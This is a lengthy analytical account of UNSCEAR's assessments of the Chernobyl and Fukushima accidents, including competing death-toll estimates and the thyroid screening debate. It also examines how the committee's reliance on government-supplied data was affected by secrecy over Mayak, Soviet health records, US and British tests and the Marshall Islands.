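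### Five death tolls

In early 2003 eight international bodies, including UNSCEAR, joined Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to form the Chernobyl Forum. According to the IAEA, the Forum's task was to produce "authoritative consensual statements" about the accident's effects. The Forum relied heavily on UNSCEAR's 2000 report, so its agreement with the committee did not independently confirm the committee's findings.

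In 2005 the Forum announced that the accident could eventually kill about 4,000 people. Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health* divides this total into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer and a projected 3,940 deaths from other cancers. The 47 were the 28 early victims and all 19 patients who died later, including one who died in an accident.

The projection came from a 1996 study by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, who also projected about 5,000 deaths among seven million people in less contaminated areas. The Forum's publicity left out these 5,000 deaths. The WHO's full health report of 2006 included them, for a total of about 9,000.

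Three wider sets of estimates also appeared in 2006. Cardis and colleagues extended their projection to most of Europe. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, who with Gilmour had earlier argued that undetectable deaths still matter, wrote *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (TORCH) for a Green member of the European Parliament. Greenpeace published estimates too, some by scientists from the affected countries.

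| Estimate | People counted | Period | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | About 600,000 workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Lifetime | Risk model based mainly on bomb survivors, no threshold | 4,000 |
| WHO | The same people and 7 million other residents of contaminated areas | Lifetime | The same | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | About 570 million Europeans | To 2065 | Newer US National Academies risk model | 16,000 |
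| TORCH | Everyone exposed worldwide | All future doses | 600,000 person-sieverts × 5 to 10 per cent | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Greenpeace | Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 1990–2004 | Death rates in more and less contaminated areas | 200,000 |

The next table shows how much the estimates depend on whom they include. To keep the method fixed, it uses the committee's 2008 doses and a risk of 5 per cent per sievert for every group.

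| Group | Collective dose to 2005 (person-Sv) | Projected deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery workers | 61,200 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Evacuees | 3,600 | 180 | 3,240 |
| Residents of contaminated areas | 58,900 | 2,945 | 6,185 |
| Others in Belarus, Ukraine and part of Russia | 66,100 | 3,305 | 9,490 |
| Rest of Europe | 130,000 | 6,500 | 15,990 |

The total grows fivefold between the second row and the last, although the risk per sievert stays the same. Most of the gap between the Forum's estimate and that of Cardis and colleagues therefore comes from which people they counted.

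The gap between 16,000 and the TORCH figures has other causes. Adding the doses that residents will receive after 2005 raises the total to about 19,000. Using the committee's older collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts gives 30,000, and doubling the assumed risk per sievert gives 60,000.

The committee accused the TORCH report of choosing the highest published values and of overstating how much fallout had landed outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. It said only 23 per cent of the caesium had fallen in the rest of Europe. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because by the committee's own figures the rest of Europe received about 40 per cent of the collective dose in the table.

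Unlike the other figures in the comparison, which come from multiplying doses by a risk, Greenpeace's figure assumes that radiation explains why more people died in contaminated areas than in cleaner ones. But death rates rose across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, and the areas may have differed in poverty, drinking or the age of their residents. If 200,000 deaths were due to radiation, the risk would be about one death per person-sievert within eighteen years, twenty times the usual lifetime estimate. Greenpeace also published a projection of about 93,000 cancer deaths, based on Belarusian cancer statistics.

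### Why the committee gave no number

In 2008 the committee reviewed several of these projections but declined to make its own, citing "unacceptable uncertainties". It said that for the past decade it had avoided projecting cases from low doses. Its position on collective dose had not changed. In 1988 it had added up the doses without converting them into deaths, and it published collective doses again in 2008.

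UNSCEAR's reasons for not projecting deaths anticipated the general advice of 2012 against multiplying tiny doses by large populations. Most of the people had received less than 30 millisieverts over twenty years, and UNSCEAR saw no firm basis for predicting illness at such doses. Any projection could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. UNSCEAR also worried that readers would treat projected deaths of unidentified people as equivalent to the deaths of the 28 emergency workers, whom doctors knew by name.

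These reasons apply well to Spain or Britain, but much less to the recovery workers. Their average dose was 117 millisieverts, and the committee accepted that there was reasonable evidence of extra cancer above 100 millisieverts, at least when people receive the dose quickly. The committee could have given a range for the workers alone.

Critics accuse the committee of minimising the disaster. The TORCH report said that UNSCEAR's 2000 report and the Forum had largely ignored the rest of Europe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause* argues that the effects extend to Europe and beyond, and notes that estimating them requires collecting the committee's doses from several publications. The historian Kate Brown has used Soviet archives to argue that officials concealed much more widespread illness.

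The committee replied that it reports what good studies can support. It preferred projections expressed as percentages, which show how small the increase is beside ordinary cancer. But it acknowledged in an appendix to its 2008 assessment that the projected cancers "could potentially be substantial in absolute terms". In the general conclusions, it wrote instead that most residents "need not live in fear of serious health consequences". This may be sound advice for an individual with a low dose, but it omits the appendix's point about the population as a whole.

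The charge of minimising is therefore fairer as a criticism of the presentation than of the science. The committee reported the rising count of thyroid cancers and accepted new evidence on leukaemia and cataracts, neither of which was reassuring. It also acknowledged the widespread anxiety and depression that followed the accident, but left the Forum to study them because they did not result from radiation dose.

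### Newer findings, including exposed parents' children

The committee's 2025 cancer review strengthened the basis for the thyroid estimates, because its risk models for Ukrainians and atomic-bomb survivors matched. New research has also reopened the question of hereditary harm.

Everyone is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent was born with. In 2021, Meredith Yeager and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 130 children of Chernobyl recovery workers and evacuees. They found no more of these mutations in children whose parents had received higher doses of radiation.

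In 2025 a German-led team reanalysed the same 130 genomes, looking only for clusters of new mutations within 20 letters of DNA, the kind of damage that a single radiation track might leave. It also studied 110 children of German military radar operators, whose equipment had emitted stray X-rays, and 1,275 children of unexposed parents.

After correcting for false detections, the team estimated 0.61 clusters per child in the Chernobyl group, 0.34 in the radar group and 0.20 in the unexposed group. The number rose with the father's dose. The correction was large because only about a quarter of the clusters the team checked were real. The radar operators' doses were also hard to reconstruct decades later.

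The two studies are compatible, since an extra cluster in every second or third child would barely change the total number of mutations. If other researchers confirm the result, it will be some of the first direct evidence that radiation can cause inherited changes in human DNA. It would not show that the children are less healthy, because most new mutations fall in parts of DNA where they do no known harm.

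## The Fukushima assessments

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami it caused cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. Three reactors overheated and melted down. They released about a tenth as much iodine-131 and about a fifth as much caesium-137 into the air as Chernobyl had, and the wind carried most of it over the Pacific. The government evacuated about 78,000 people in the first days, nearly all from within 20 kilometres of the plant. That spring it moved another 10,000 out of contaminated districts north-west of the plant.

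### A report in two years

The committee decided in May 2011 to assess the accident. More than 80 experts from 18 countries and five international organizations did the work, according to UNSCEAR (2014). Japan supplied most of the data and lent an expert to the secretariat, and 25 other states sent information. The experts also considered measurements by non-governmental organizations. They used little information that appeared after October 2012. Delegations examined the draft in May 2013, at a session where a Japanese scientist, Yoshiharu Yonekura, served as rapporteur. The General Assembly received the findings that October, and the full report came out in April 2014.

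Few people in the worst-affected areas had been measured for radioactivity in their bodies, so the experts mostly calculated doses from contamination of the soil and food. They warned that the results might be too high. The first direct measurements implied internal doses to the thyroid three to five times lower than calculated, and internal doses to the whole body up to ten times lower.

The committee published new estimates in March 2021 in its 2020/2021 report. The figures below are averages for a group or district, except for the highest worker dose.

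| Group | 2013 report | 2020/2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated adults, effective dose | under 10 mSv before and during evacuation | up to about 6 mSv in the first year |
| Evacuated infants, thyroid dose | up to about 80 mGy | about 2 to 30 mGy in the first year |
| Plant workers, effective dose | 12 mSv over 19 months | 13 mSv over the first year |
| Highest thyroid dose to a worker | 12 Gy | 32 Gy |

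### Why the estimates changed

The largest correction was to the estimated doses from food. In 2011 inspectors were looking for contaminated food to keep off the market, so their samples were more contaminated than what people typically ate. When instruments detected no radioactivity in a sample, the committee had assumed it contained 10 becquerels per kilogram. For later years it had assumed, based on European experience, that cattle grazed outdoors for much of the year, but about 95 per cent of Fukushima's cattle were in barns eating stored feed. Researchers had since analysed whole meals, in some studies by asking people to set aside a second portion of everything they ate. With this evidence, UNSCEAR cut its estimates of doses from food and water at least tenfold.

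Two other changes each halved part of the estimated thyroid dose. The first accounted for the Japanese diet, which is rich in iodine, largely from seaweed, so the thyroid takes up less radioactive iodine. The second accounted for time spent indoors, where houses filter the air, which the 2013 report had not done. Critics object especially to the first change because not everyone in Japan eats a traditional diet. The committee recognized this and calculated separate figures for people who eat a Western diet.

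Some corrections raised the dose estimates. Radiation from caesium on the ground faded more slowly than the committee had expected, which raised its estimates of external doses by several tens of per cent. Scans of six heavily exposed workers showed that most had smaller thyroids than in the standard model, so the same amount of iodine had given five of them a larger dose than previously thought.

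The committee calculated that evacuation had spared some adults up to 40 millisieverts and some infants up to 500 milligrays to the thyroid. But the evacuation also led to deaths. More than 50 hospital patients died during it or soon after, and more than 100 elderly people may have died because of it in the following months.

### How few thyroids anyone measured

Iodine-131 decays so quickly that researchers had only a few weeks to measure it in people. In late March 2011 a government team held detectors to the necks of 1,080 children in three municipalities. None exceeded the screening level, which corresponded to a dose of about 100 milligrays to a one-year-old's thyroid. Other teams measured a few hundred more people, many of them adults, whereas Soviet technicians had measured hundreds of thousands of people after Chernobyl.

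The 1,080 children were about three in every thousand of those whom the prefecture later invited for thyroid screening. For the rest, the committee had to estimate how much iodine was in the air at each place and hour, and where people were. It judged that the true average dose for a municipality could be about twice its estimate. Individual doses varied more, and most were between a third of the local average and three times that average. UNSCEAR doubts that further research will narrow these ranges much, because nobody can now make the missing measurements.

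### What the screening found

In October 2011, as part of the Fukushima Health Management Survey, Fukushima Prefecture began offering ultrasound examinations to everyone who had been 18 or younger at the time of the accident. Doctors took cells from suspicious lumps with a fine needle, and surgeons removed many of the tumours.

| Round | People screened | Confirmed or suspected cancers | Per 100,000 screened |
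|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2011 | 300,472 | 116 | 39 |
| Second, from 2014 | 270,540 | 71 | 26 |
| Third, from 2016 | 217,921 | 31 | 14 |
| Fourth, from 2018 | 183,410 | 39 | 21 |

The fifth round began in 2020, and fewer than half of those invited took part. A sixth round began in 2023. These cases and others from separate examinations at ages 25 and 30 bring the total to more than 300.

Even that count is incomplete. *Merging of the Fukushima Health Management Survey* compares the survey's cases with cancer registries for 2012 to 2018. The survey had recorded 212 cancers, and the registries added 42. Doctors had found 24 of these 42 while following patients for another health condition. Most of those 24 had already taken part in the survey, which had recommended a detailed examination.

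### Screening or radiation

Thyroid cancer is normally very rare in children, so the first results alarmed many people. In 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues argued that radiation was the main cause. They started from Japan's usual rate of about three new cases per million young people a year. Ultrasound finds tumours before they cause symptoms, so one round of screening should collect several years' cases at once. Tsuda and colleagues assumed four years:

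expected cases = 3 per million a year × 4 years = 12 per million

In one central district the survey had found 605 per million, about fifty times as many.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that these tumours would otherwise have been diagnosed within four years. Most thyroid cancers appear in adulthood, and some never cause symptoms. By the committee's figures, somewhat more than one in a hundred of Fukushima's youngest girls, or over 10,000 per million, would develop thyroid cancer during their lives even without the accident. Ultrasound would have to find only a small fraction of these cancers early to produce the survey's numbers. When South Korea began screening adults for reasons unrelated to radiation, diagnoses also rose steeply, but deaths hardly changed.

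A better comparison is with unexposed children who had the same examination. Researchers screened 4,365 children in three distant prefectures and found cysts and lumps about as often as in Fukushima. They also found one cancer, when at Fukushima's first-round rate they would have expected between one and two. This fits the screening explanation, but the group was too small to rule out a considerable effect of radiation.

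The doses are the strongest evidence against a fiftyfold increase from radiation. At an excess relative risk of 8 per gray, the upper figure from one case-control study after Chernobyl, a fiftyfold increase would require a dose of about 6 grays, more than 400 times the committee's average of 13 milligrays for infants. Even if the risk per gray were three times as high, the dose would have to be more than 150 times that average. The committee's dose estimates may be too low, but hardly by that much. This does not rule out a small contribution from radiation. Among girls who were under six or not yet born, UNSCEAR itself inferred 16 to 50 extra cases over their lifetimes, compared with about 650 that would occur anyway.

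Comparisons between regions are less clear. If radiation were the main cause, cancer should be more common where doses were higher. Tsuda and colleagues found 2.6 times as many cases in the central district as in the least contaminated area, but the margin of error was just wide enough to include no difference. Most later studies found no significant trend. A few did, including one by Hidehiko Yamamoto and colleagues covering all 59 municipalities. UNSCEAR objected that they had used caesium on the ground as a measure of dose and ignored evacuation. In the second round, children with suspicious lumps who lived in less contaminated areas were less likely to have a needle test, which could create a false trend.

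One analysis of the second round grouped municipalities by estimated thyroid dose from iodine inside the body. The rate in the middle-dose group was 1.5 times the rate in the lowest-dose group, and the rate in the highest-dose group was 0.63 times the rate in the lowest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The result counts against a strong effect, but some municipalities may be in the wrong group because so few people's thyroids were measured.

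The patients' ages support screening, rather than radiation, as the explanation for the cancers. After Chernobyl, many of the cancers were in people exposed before the age of five, when the thyroid is most sensitive to radiation. UNSCEAR counted only one such case in the first four rounds of screening in Fukushima. Half of the patients had been 14 or older at the time of the accident, and thyroid cancer becomes more common through adolescence even without radiation exposure. Those who were youngest at the time of the accident are now reaching those ages, so later rounds will be a better test.

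The timing of the cases can be used to support either side. Doctors found the first 116 cases within about four years of the accident, sooner than the increase began after Chernobyl. But specialists had also thought the Chernobyl cancers came too soon to be caused by radiation, and they were wrong. Screening explains the second round less easily, because most of its 71 patients had needed no further tests in the first. If their tumours had been growing slowly for many years, the first examination should have found more of them. Some tumours may grow quickly in adolescence and then stop, which would explain the new cases without making them dangerous.

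Surgeons in Fukushima reported that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in about three-quarters of their early patients. Critics see this as proof that the tumours were not harmless, but thyroid cancer often spreads this way in young people, and nearly all of them survive it. Nobody can tell which patients would have been better off without surgery.

UNSCEAR concluded that "on the balance of available evidence" the large increase in thyroid cancers was not the result of radiation. It attributed the increase to "ultrasensitive screening procedures", and warned that such screening could cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment. If authorities screen children after a future accident, UNSCEAR wants them to examine an unexposed group in the same way. Fukushima's programme began as a health service for worried families and was not designed to determine whether radiation caused the cancers.

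The committee also changed its forecast for thyroid cancer. In 2013 it had thought that an increase might become discernible, meaning that statisticians could detect it above normal variation, if doses were near the top of its range. By 2021 it considered this unlikely for every age group. It was slightly less sure about leukaemia. Among children who were five or younger, it inferred 10 to 40 extra cases by the age of 40, on top of about 160. It acknowledged in the body of the report, but not in the general conclusions, that an increase of that size might be detectable.

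### The WHO's calculation

The World Health Organization published its own assessment in February 2013, three months before the committee met. It calculated lifetime risks for people in the most contaminated places:

- For girls exposed as infants, the risk of thyroid cancer rose from about 0.75 to 1.25 per cent. Their risk of breast cancer rose by about 6 per cent of its usual level, and of all solid cancers by about 4 per cent.
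- For boys exposed as infants, the risk of leukaemia rose by about 7 per cent of its usual level.

The thyroid figure means five extra cases among 1,000 girls. This calculated increase would be hard to detect among so few people.

The WHO had used early data and deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that people in the later evacuation area stayed there for four months. *WHO Reports and UNSCEAR 2013 Report* (2015), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the WHO's first-year effective doses for the prefecture as 1 to 50 millisieverts. The WHO's thyroid doses for the most exposed infants were 100 to 200 milligrays. At the committee's later maximum average of 30 milligrays, the extra thyroid risk would be at most about 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.5.

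UNSCEAR and the WHO disagreed less than their headlines suggested. UNSCEAR drew on the WHO's risk assessment in 2013 and accepted that radiation might cause some cancers. But the WHO gave parents of the most exposed children an estimate of the added risk, while UNSCEAR mainly told them in its summary that the increase would not be detectable in the statistics.

### Critics and replies

In 2014 affiliates of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War published a detailed critique of the first report. They argued that the committee had relied on low estimates of the release and on unreliable food samples, and had neglected the special vulnerability of unborn children. Later evidence confirmed that the food samples were unrepresentative, but showed that they had led the committee to overestimate doses. The 2020/2021 report added estimates for unborn children.

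The physicians also complained that the committee had published a collective dose without estimating the cancer deaths it implied. In 2013 the committee had put the lifetime total for Japan's population at about 48,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that projects 2,400 cancer deaths among 128 million people. The committee effectively answered the complaint in 2021 by repeating its advice against such calculations.

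Anand Grover, the UN special rapporteur on the right to health, had visited Japan in November 2012 and reported in May 2013. He mainly criticized the government, and he wanted it to monitor the health of everyone in areas where the added dose exceeded 1 millisievert a year and to give residents a say in decisions. The government rejected parts of his report as lacking a scientific basis. Grover's argument did not depend on whether cancers would be discernible, because he was asking what the state owed to people it could not assure of their safety, a question outside the committee's mandate.

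Other critics doubt the committee's independence. Kataoka's *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, calls the second report a "unilateral assessment". UNSCEAR says its secretariat checked all the experts for conflicts of interest. Japanese scientists took part in the work, but a British scientist led it, and most of the lead writers came from outside Japan. Even with these safeguards, the experts still depended on Japanese data.

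### Reception in Japan

The committee made more effort to explain its work in Japan than it usually does. In 2013 it planned leaflets, posters and a better website, and its representatives later held public meetings in Fukushima. In July 2022 its former chair, Gillian Hirth, led a delegation that presented the new findings in Tokyo and in Iwaki, a city in Fukushima.

Accounts of the committee's findings did not always keep its careful wording. The Japanese site Synodos first explains that no discernible effects are expected, then says that the exposure "will not affect the health of the inhabitants", a reading the committee had expressly warned against.

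Japanese law can treat a cancer as work-related without scientific proof of its cause. By the end of 2018 the government had compensated six people who had worked at the plant after the accident, three of them for leukaemia. The committee pointed out that these awards did not prove radiation had caused the cancers. A worker with leukaemia may qualify for compensation if their dose averaged at least 5 millisieverts a year from first exposure to diagnosis. The Japan Times' *53,000 Fukushima nuclear plant workers received high radiation doses* (2026) reports how many workers have reached that annual level. Children with thyroid cancer have no such scheme. In January 2022 six young patients sued the plant's operator, TEPCO, which has used the committee's dose estimates in its defence.

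Fear of radiation has faded more in Fukushima than elsewhere in Japan. *Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan* (Takamura, 2026) reports a survey of 5,257 adults in May 2024. Fukushima's residents knew more about radiation than other Japanese people and thought it less dangerous to health, whereas earlier studies had found a different pattern. The committee's reports may have helped, but residents had also received years of local measurements and advice, and some of the most worried people had moved away.

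## Dependence on data that governments disclose

UNSCEAR has no laboratory, no monitoring stations and no right to enter a plant or a hospital, so it can assess only what governments submit and scientists publish. It relied on Soviet data to assess the injuries at Chernobyl and mainly on Japanese data to assess Fukushima. The government that knows most about a test or an accident often has the most reason to play it down.

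Evidence may be missing because nobody collected it, or because a government collected it and keeps it secret. A government may also submit accurate data but omit data that would change the conclusions. Secret files can become public decades later, but measurements that nobody made usually cannot be recovered. Selective omission is the hardest of these gaps to detect, because nothing in the submitted data shows what the government left out.

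### Who supplied the evidence in the 1950s

The US delegate told the UN General Assembly that the United States had supplied a fifth of the papers for the 1958 report, helped set up monitoring stations abroad, and trained people from ten countries to measure fallout. But Arthur Lall of India called the data, most of which came from a few countries, "grossly inadequate" for working out worldwide averages.

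The People's Republic of China, with more than a fifth of the world's people, was outside the UN. If fallout there had been twice as heavy as elsewhere, a world average that left it out would have been about 18 per cent too low. That error is small compared with the fortyfold range in the committee's genetic estimates. Gaps matter much more where doses are exceptional, because leaving out one badly contaminated district hardly changes a world average, so the average would not reveal the omission.

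Openness also suited American policy. The US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of diplomatic papers, includes a secret telegram from May 1958 that contrasted American openness with Soviet secrecy.

The committee might have depended less on governments if it had gathered its own data. In 1958 the Secretary-General suggested, among other things, an international monitoring service and an international laboratory. Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, objected that these would distract the committee and duplicate other bodies' work. France and South Africa also opposed giving the committee new tasks. An international service would also have collected debris from every member's bombs, a likely difficulty that none of them mentioned.

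### What fallout reveals about a bomb

Intelligence services had been collecting fallout since the 1940s. In September 1949, filters on an American aircraft over the North Pacific caught debris from the first Soviet bomb, which Moscow had not announced.

Chemists can date such debris by comparing two isotopes that decay at different speeds. Strontium-89 has a half-life of about 51 days, and strontium-90 barely decays in that time, so the ratio of the first to the second halves roughly every 51 days:

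ratio now = ratio at the explosion × ½^(days since the explosion ÷ 51)

If the ratio has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the bomb exploded about 102 days earlier.

Fallout can also show how a bomb worked. Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash that fell on the *Lucky Dragon* in 1954. This isotope forms when very fast neutrons, such as those from nuclear fusion, strike ordinary uranium. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used the Japanese results to work out that the Bravo bomb got much of its power from a uranium casing, which the United States had not disclosed.

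Herran traced the military origins of fallout monitoring. Because of these origins, governments probably paid for more monitoring than they would have for health alone, but they also had reasons to withhold results from the committee. Even a measurement of a rival's fallout might show how well the country that made it could detect tests. Measurements of strontium-90 in milk were safer to share because the strontium came from many tests and revealed little about any one of them.

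### The explosion at Mayak

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. According to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, the blast spread 2 million curies over a strip 8 to 9 kilometres wide and 105 long, and about 10,000 people had to leave. Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* gives a much larger contaminated area, 20,000 square kilometres with 270,000 inhabitants, mostly because it includes land with lighter contamination. For comparison, the Soviet news agency Tass put the release at Chernobyl at 50 million curies, the Deseret News reported.

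The authorities made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops, and demolished more than twenty villages, without saying why. Even the closed city beside the plant did not appear on maps (Naseer, 2023, *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster*). The accident took its name from the nearby town of Kyshtym.

Moscow admitted the explosion on 16 June 1989 and the following month sent the IAEA a report that said nobody had died. Outsiders had known for years that something had happened. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev had pieced together much of the story from Soviet papers on radioactive lakes, plants and animals, although the papers did not explain where the radioactivity had come from. A CIA file released in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who said that hundreds of people had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

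*An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, by Soran and Stillman of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, accepted that a contaminated area existed but completely rejected Medvedev's claim that a waste accident had caused it. Medvedev was right about the waste, so even specialists with access to American intelligence had established the contamination from outside the Soviet Union but got its cause wrong.

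The explosion happened less than nine months before the committee finished its first report. Soviet scientists took part in the committee's work, though they may not have known about the explosion. For the next three decades, no government gave the committee an official account it could use. UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the Public from Man-made Sources of Radiation* lists the manufacture of nuclear weapons among the subjects of the committee's 1993 report, the first full report after the Soviet admission. At least 35 years therefore passed before a full report could assess the explosion from official Soviet data.

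The secrecy had little effect on the worldwide estimates. Even if all 270,000 people in Rabl's larger area had received 100 millisieverts, the average for the world's population of nearly three billion would have risen by only about 0.01 millisieverts. The secrecy did more harm by concealing evidence about long exposure. From 1949 to 1956 Mayak also discharged radioactive waste into the Techa river, on which villagers depended, and in 1967 the wind scattered contaminated dust from the dry bed of Lake Karachay. *Nuclear accidents in the former Soviet Union* reports that the accidents in the region affected more than half a million people.

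Many of these people received their doses over months or years, unlike the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Studying them could have helped show whether slow exposure is safer than sudden exposure, but publications confirming the releases began to appear only in the early 1990s, according to DSA (2008), Norway's radiation protection authority.

### What the Soviet Union disclosed after 1986

After Chernobyl, the Soviet government shared some information and kept some secret. Guskova and eleven other Soviet specialists wrote an account of the emergency workers' injuries, which nobody else could have written because nobody else had the patients' complete records. The committee was still using their figures two decades later. But the government also classified its projection of thyroid cancers and restricted health data from contaminated areas until June 1989.

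In August 1986 Giovanni Silini, the committee's secretary, called for a long-term health study like the one of the atomic bomb survivors. The historian Kate Brown found his letter in UNSCEAR's archive and describes it in *Chernobyl's hidden legacy* (2017). Soviet officials responded to such requests by saying they needed no help. They said that only the firefighters with acute radiation sickness had suffered, and that they were monitoring people living nearby and saw no change in their health.

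In *The Big Secret in the Academy Is That Most Research Is Secret*, an essay for the American Association of University Professors, Brown reports that doctors in Ukraine alone examined 70,000 children and more than 100,000 adults that summer.

In 1989, the Soviet government asked first the WHO and then the IAEA for an outside opinion, as angry crowds protested and doctors in Ukraine and Belarus contradicted Moscow. The resulting International Chernobyl Project compared about 800 people in contaminated villages with about 800 in cleaner ones. Its teams did not receive Soviet doctors' dose records. According to Brown, the KGB regarded these records as Soviet intellectual property, and during the experts' first summer of visits, thieves took four computers that held dose data. In a report published by the IAEA, the project's advisers acknowledged limits on time, staff and money but said the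 teams had examined vast quantities of data.

The project reported in 1991 that it had found no health effects it could attribute to radiation. Brown argues that this discouraged donors. The UN had hoped to raise $646 million for resettlement, medical aid and a long-term study, but its appeal brought in less than $6 million. If she is right, donors declined to fund the collection of new data partly because of an assessment made without the secret records.

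Researchers later followed thousands of Ukrainians for thyroid cancer and leukaemia, so Brown overstates the case when she writes that no long-term study took place. But nobody carried out the broader study of general health that Silini seems to have had in mind.

### The dispute over Brown's archives

In the Ukrainian health ministry's archives, Brown found hundreds of reports of widespread illness from 1986 to 1991. Cases of anaemia had doubled between 1985 and 1988. In 1988, 80 per cent of the children examined in one contaminated region had respiratory disease, and 28 per cent had glandular disorders. In Ivankiv, where many recovery workers lived, 92 per cent had a chronic illness. Doctors also reported more miscarriages and birth defects. The files in Minsk contained similar reports.

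Officials in Moscow and Kyiv blamed the rise in diagnoses on stress, which they called "radiophobia", and on the extra examinations. Brown replies that doctors could not have alarmed one another, because they were barred from sharing findings across districts and had no maps of the contamination. Some worked in districts that the authorities considered clean until late 1989. So many doctors had fled that clinics in the affected areas had only about 60 per cent of their staff, which should have led to fewer diagnoses.

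Brown also accuses international experts of setting evidence aside. Fred Mettler, an American delegate to UNSCEAR, led the medical part of the 1991 project. Soviet doctors gave him slides from twenty children with thyroid cancer, and he had the diagnoses checked in the United States. They were correct, yet the project reported no clear evidence of an increase. Twenty confirmed cancers do not by themselves prove an increase, but doctors had previously seen only eight or nine childhood cases a year in all of Ukraine, and the report should have mentioned them. Brown writes that in 1993 Silini's successor, Burton Bennett, recommended that UN agencies end their Chernobyl relief programmes as unnecessary, and that a 1996 review for the committee dismissed about half the studies gathered for it, mostly Soviet ones, with words such as "sloppy".

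Radiation epidemiologists have serious objections to treating the Soviet files as proof. The 80 per cent figure for respiratory disease means little without one for similar children elsewhere, since most children catch several colds a year. The anaemia figures do include a year before the accident, but families who had been told to avoid local milk and vegetables may have eaten worse, and doctors who took more blood samples would have found more anaemia. The residents' doses also seem too low to have caused anaemia. In the contaminated areas they averaged about 9 millisieverts over twenty years, while doctors normally expect a lasting effect on blood counts only at doses tens of times larger.

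The 1991 comparison of villages also counts against Brown's view. The project found more illness than expected, but about as much in the cleaner villages as in the contaminated ones. Belarusian scientists answered that the cleaner villages were not clean, because contaminated food circulated everywhere. They had found similar amounts of radioactive material in the bodies of people who had died in provinces with very different levels of contamination. If people in both groups of villages received similar doses, the comparison could have missed a real effect. But similar doses would also remove the main evidence for such an effect, which would be more illness among people with higher doses.

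Some of Brown's own arguments have this problem. Because the doctors had no maps, fear of a particular place is less likely to have influenced their diagnoses, but they also could not compare illness with dose. An equal rise in illness in districts thought to be clean might mean that those districts were contaminated, or that health was getting worse everywhere as the Soviet economy declined.

Her best argument is the history of thyroid cancer, where local doctors were right and foreign experts were slow to believe them. That is a good reason to examine the old files seriously. But thyroid cancer in children was rare, outside pathologists could check it under a microscope, and researchers later showed that it rose with each child's dose. Nobody has yet done the same for the anaemia and respiratory disease in the files. Researchers could match the medical records to the doctors' individual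 dose measurements where those survive. For patients without such measurements, it may no longer be possible to tell whether radiation caused their illness.

### The records of American and British tests

Western governments withheld evidence too. In 1982 the US Congress authorised the National Cancer Institute to estimate how much radioactive iodine Americans had received from the Nevada tests. In *Why Government Secrecy Is More Damaging to Public Health Than Nuclear Fallout*, Alvarez (2019) recalls being briefed in June 1997, when he was an Energy Department official, and noticing that the document was dated September 1992. The institute had finished the dose estimates nearly five years earlier. He and several colleagues then made sure that the estimates were released. The institute later conceded that tens of thousands of Americans had probably developed thyroid cancer from contaminated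 milk. Alvarez is a committed critic of the nuclear agencies, but he was describing events he had witnessed.

Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted in 2026 that scientists at Porton Down, a secret government laboratory, had gathered medical records of nuclear test veterans. Up to 50,000 paper files are in a warehouse and nobody has yet examined them, according to *Nuclear test veterans' medical records were gathered by secret government lab* (Boniface, 2026).

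The largest dispute concerns the 67 American tests in the Marshall Islands. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), takes its figures from an American government study. The United States has declassified more than 10 million pages, some of them heavily redacted, on subjects that include weapons tests and radiation experiments on people. Another 40 to 80 million pages await review. Declassifying further documents about the 67 tests would cost an estimated $100 million to $200 million. The $10 million that the United States agreed to provide in 2024 is only for making documents it had already handed over easier to use.

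The released papers show why the unreleased ones might matter. After the Bravo test of 1954, American officials knew that the people of Ailuk atoll would receive more than the permitted dose unless they left, but decided that the possible health risk did not justify the effort of evacuating them. Soil samples could have shown that fallout reached Ailuk, but not that officials had considered evacuation and decided against it.

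The secrecy also affected the islanders' legal position. They gave up all further claims in an agreement that took effect in 1986, when the United States controlled much of the relevant information. In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more compensation, partly because of newly declassified documents. A State Department working group found that the request did not meet the agreement's conditions, and Congress had not acted on it by 2024.

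Declassification would not fill every gap. A national radiation survey completed in 1995 analysed only 432 of about 1,200 islands in detail, and methods for measuring people's doses were limited at the time of the tests. *Addressing Nuclear Legacy in the Marshall Islands*, a UN policy brief (Narita and Abe, 2026), adds that migration and the distances between islands have scattered the evidence. It calls for the Marshallese to have more authority over their own environmental, health and historical records. Most of the available information comes from the United States, so any outside body that estimates the islanders' doses, including UNSCEAR, depends heavily on the government that exposed them to radiation.

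On 1 October 2026 the human rights office again asked the United States to release exposure data and test records, in a new report to the UN Human Rights Council. The United States had left the council the year before and did not take part, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The Marshallese delegation asked how there could be justice when those responsible told them the matter was settled.

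### What outsiders can check

Governments cannot keep fallout inside their borders. On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union, which had said nothing about the accident for two days, announced it that evening. Debris from the explosion at Mayak had stayed lower in the air and fallen mostly on Soviet territory, which helps explain why that explosion remained secret for so much longer.

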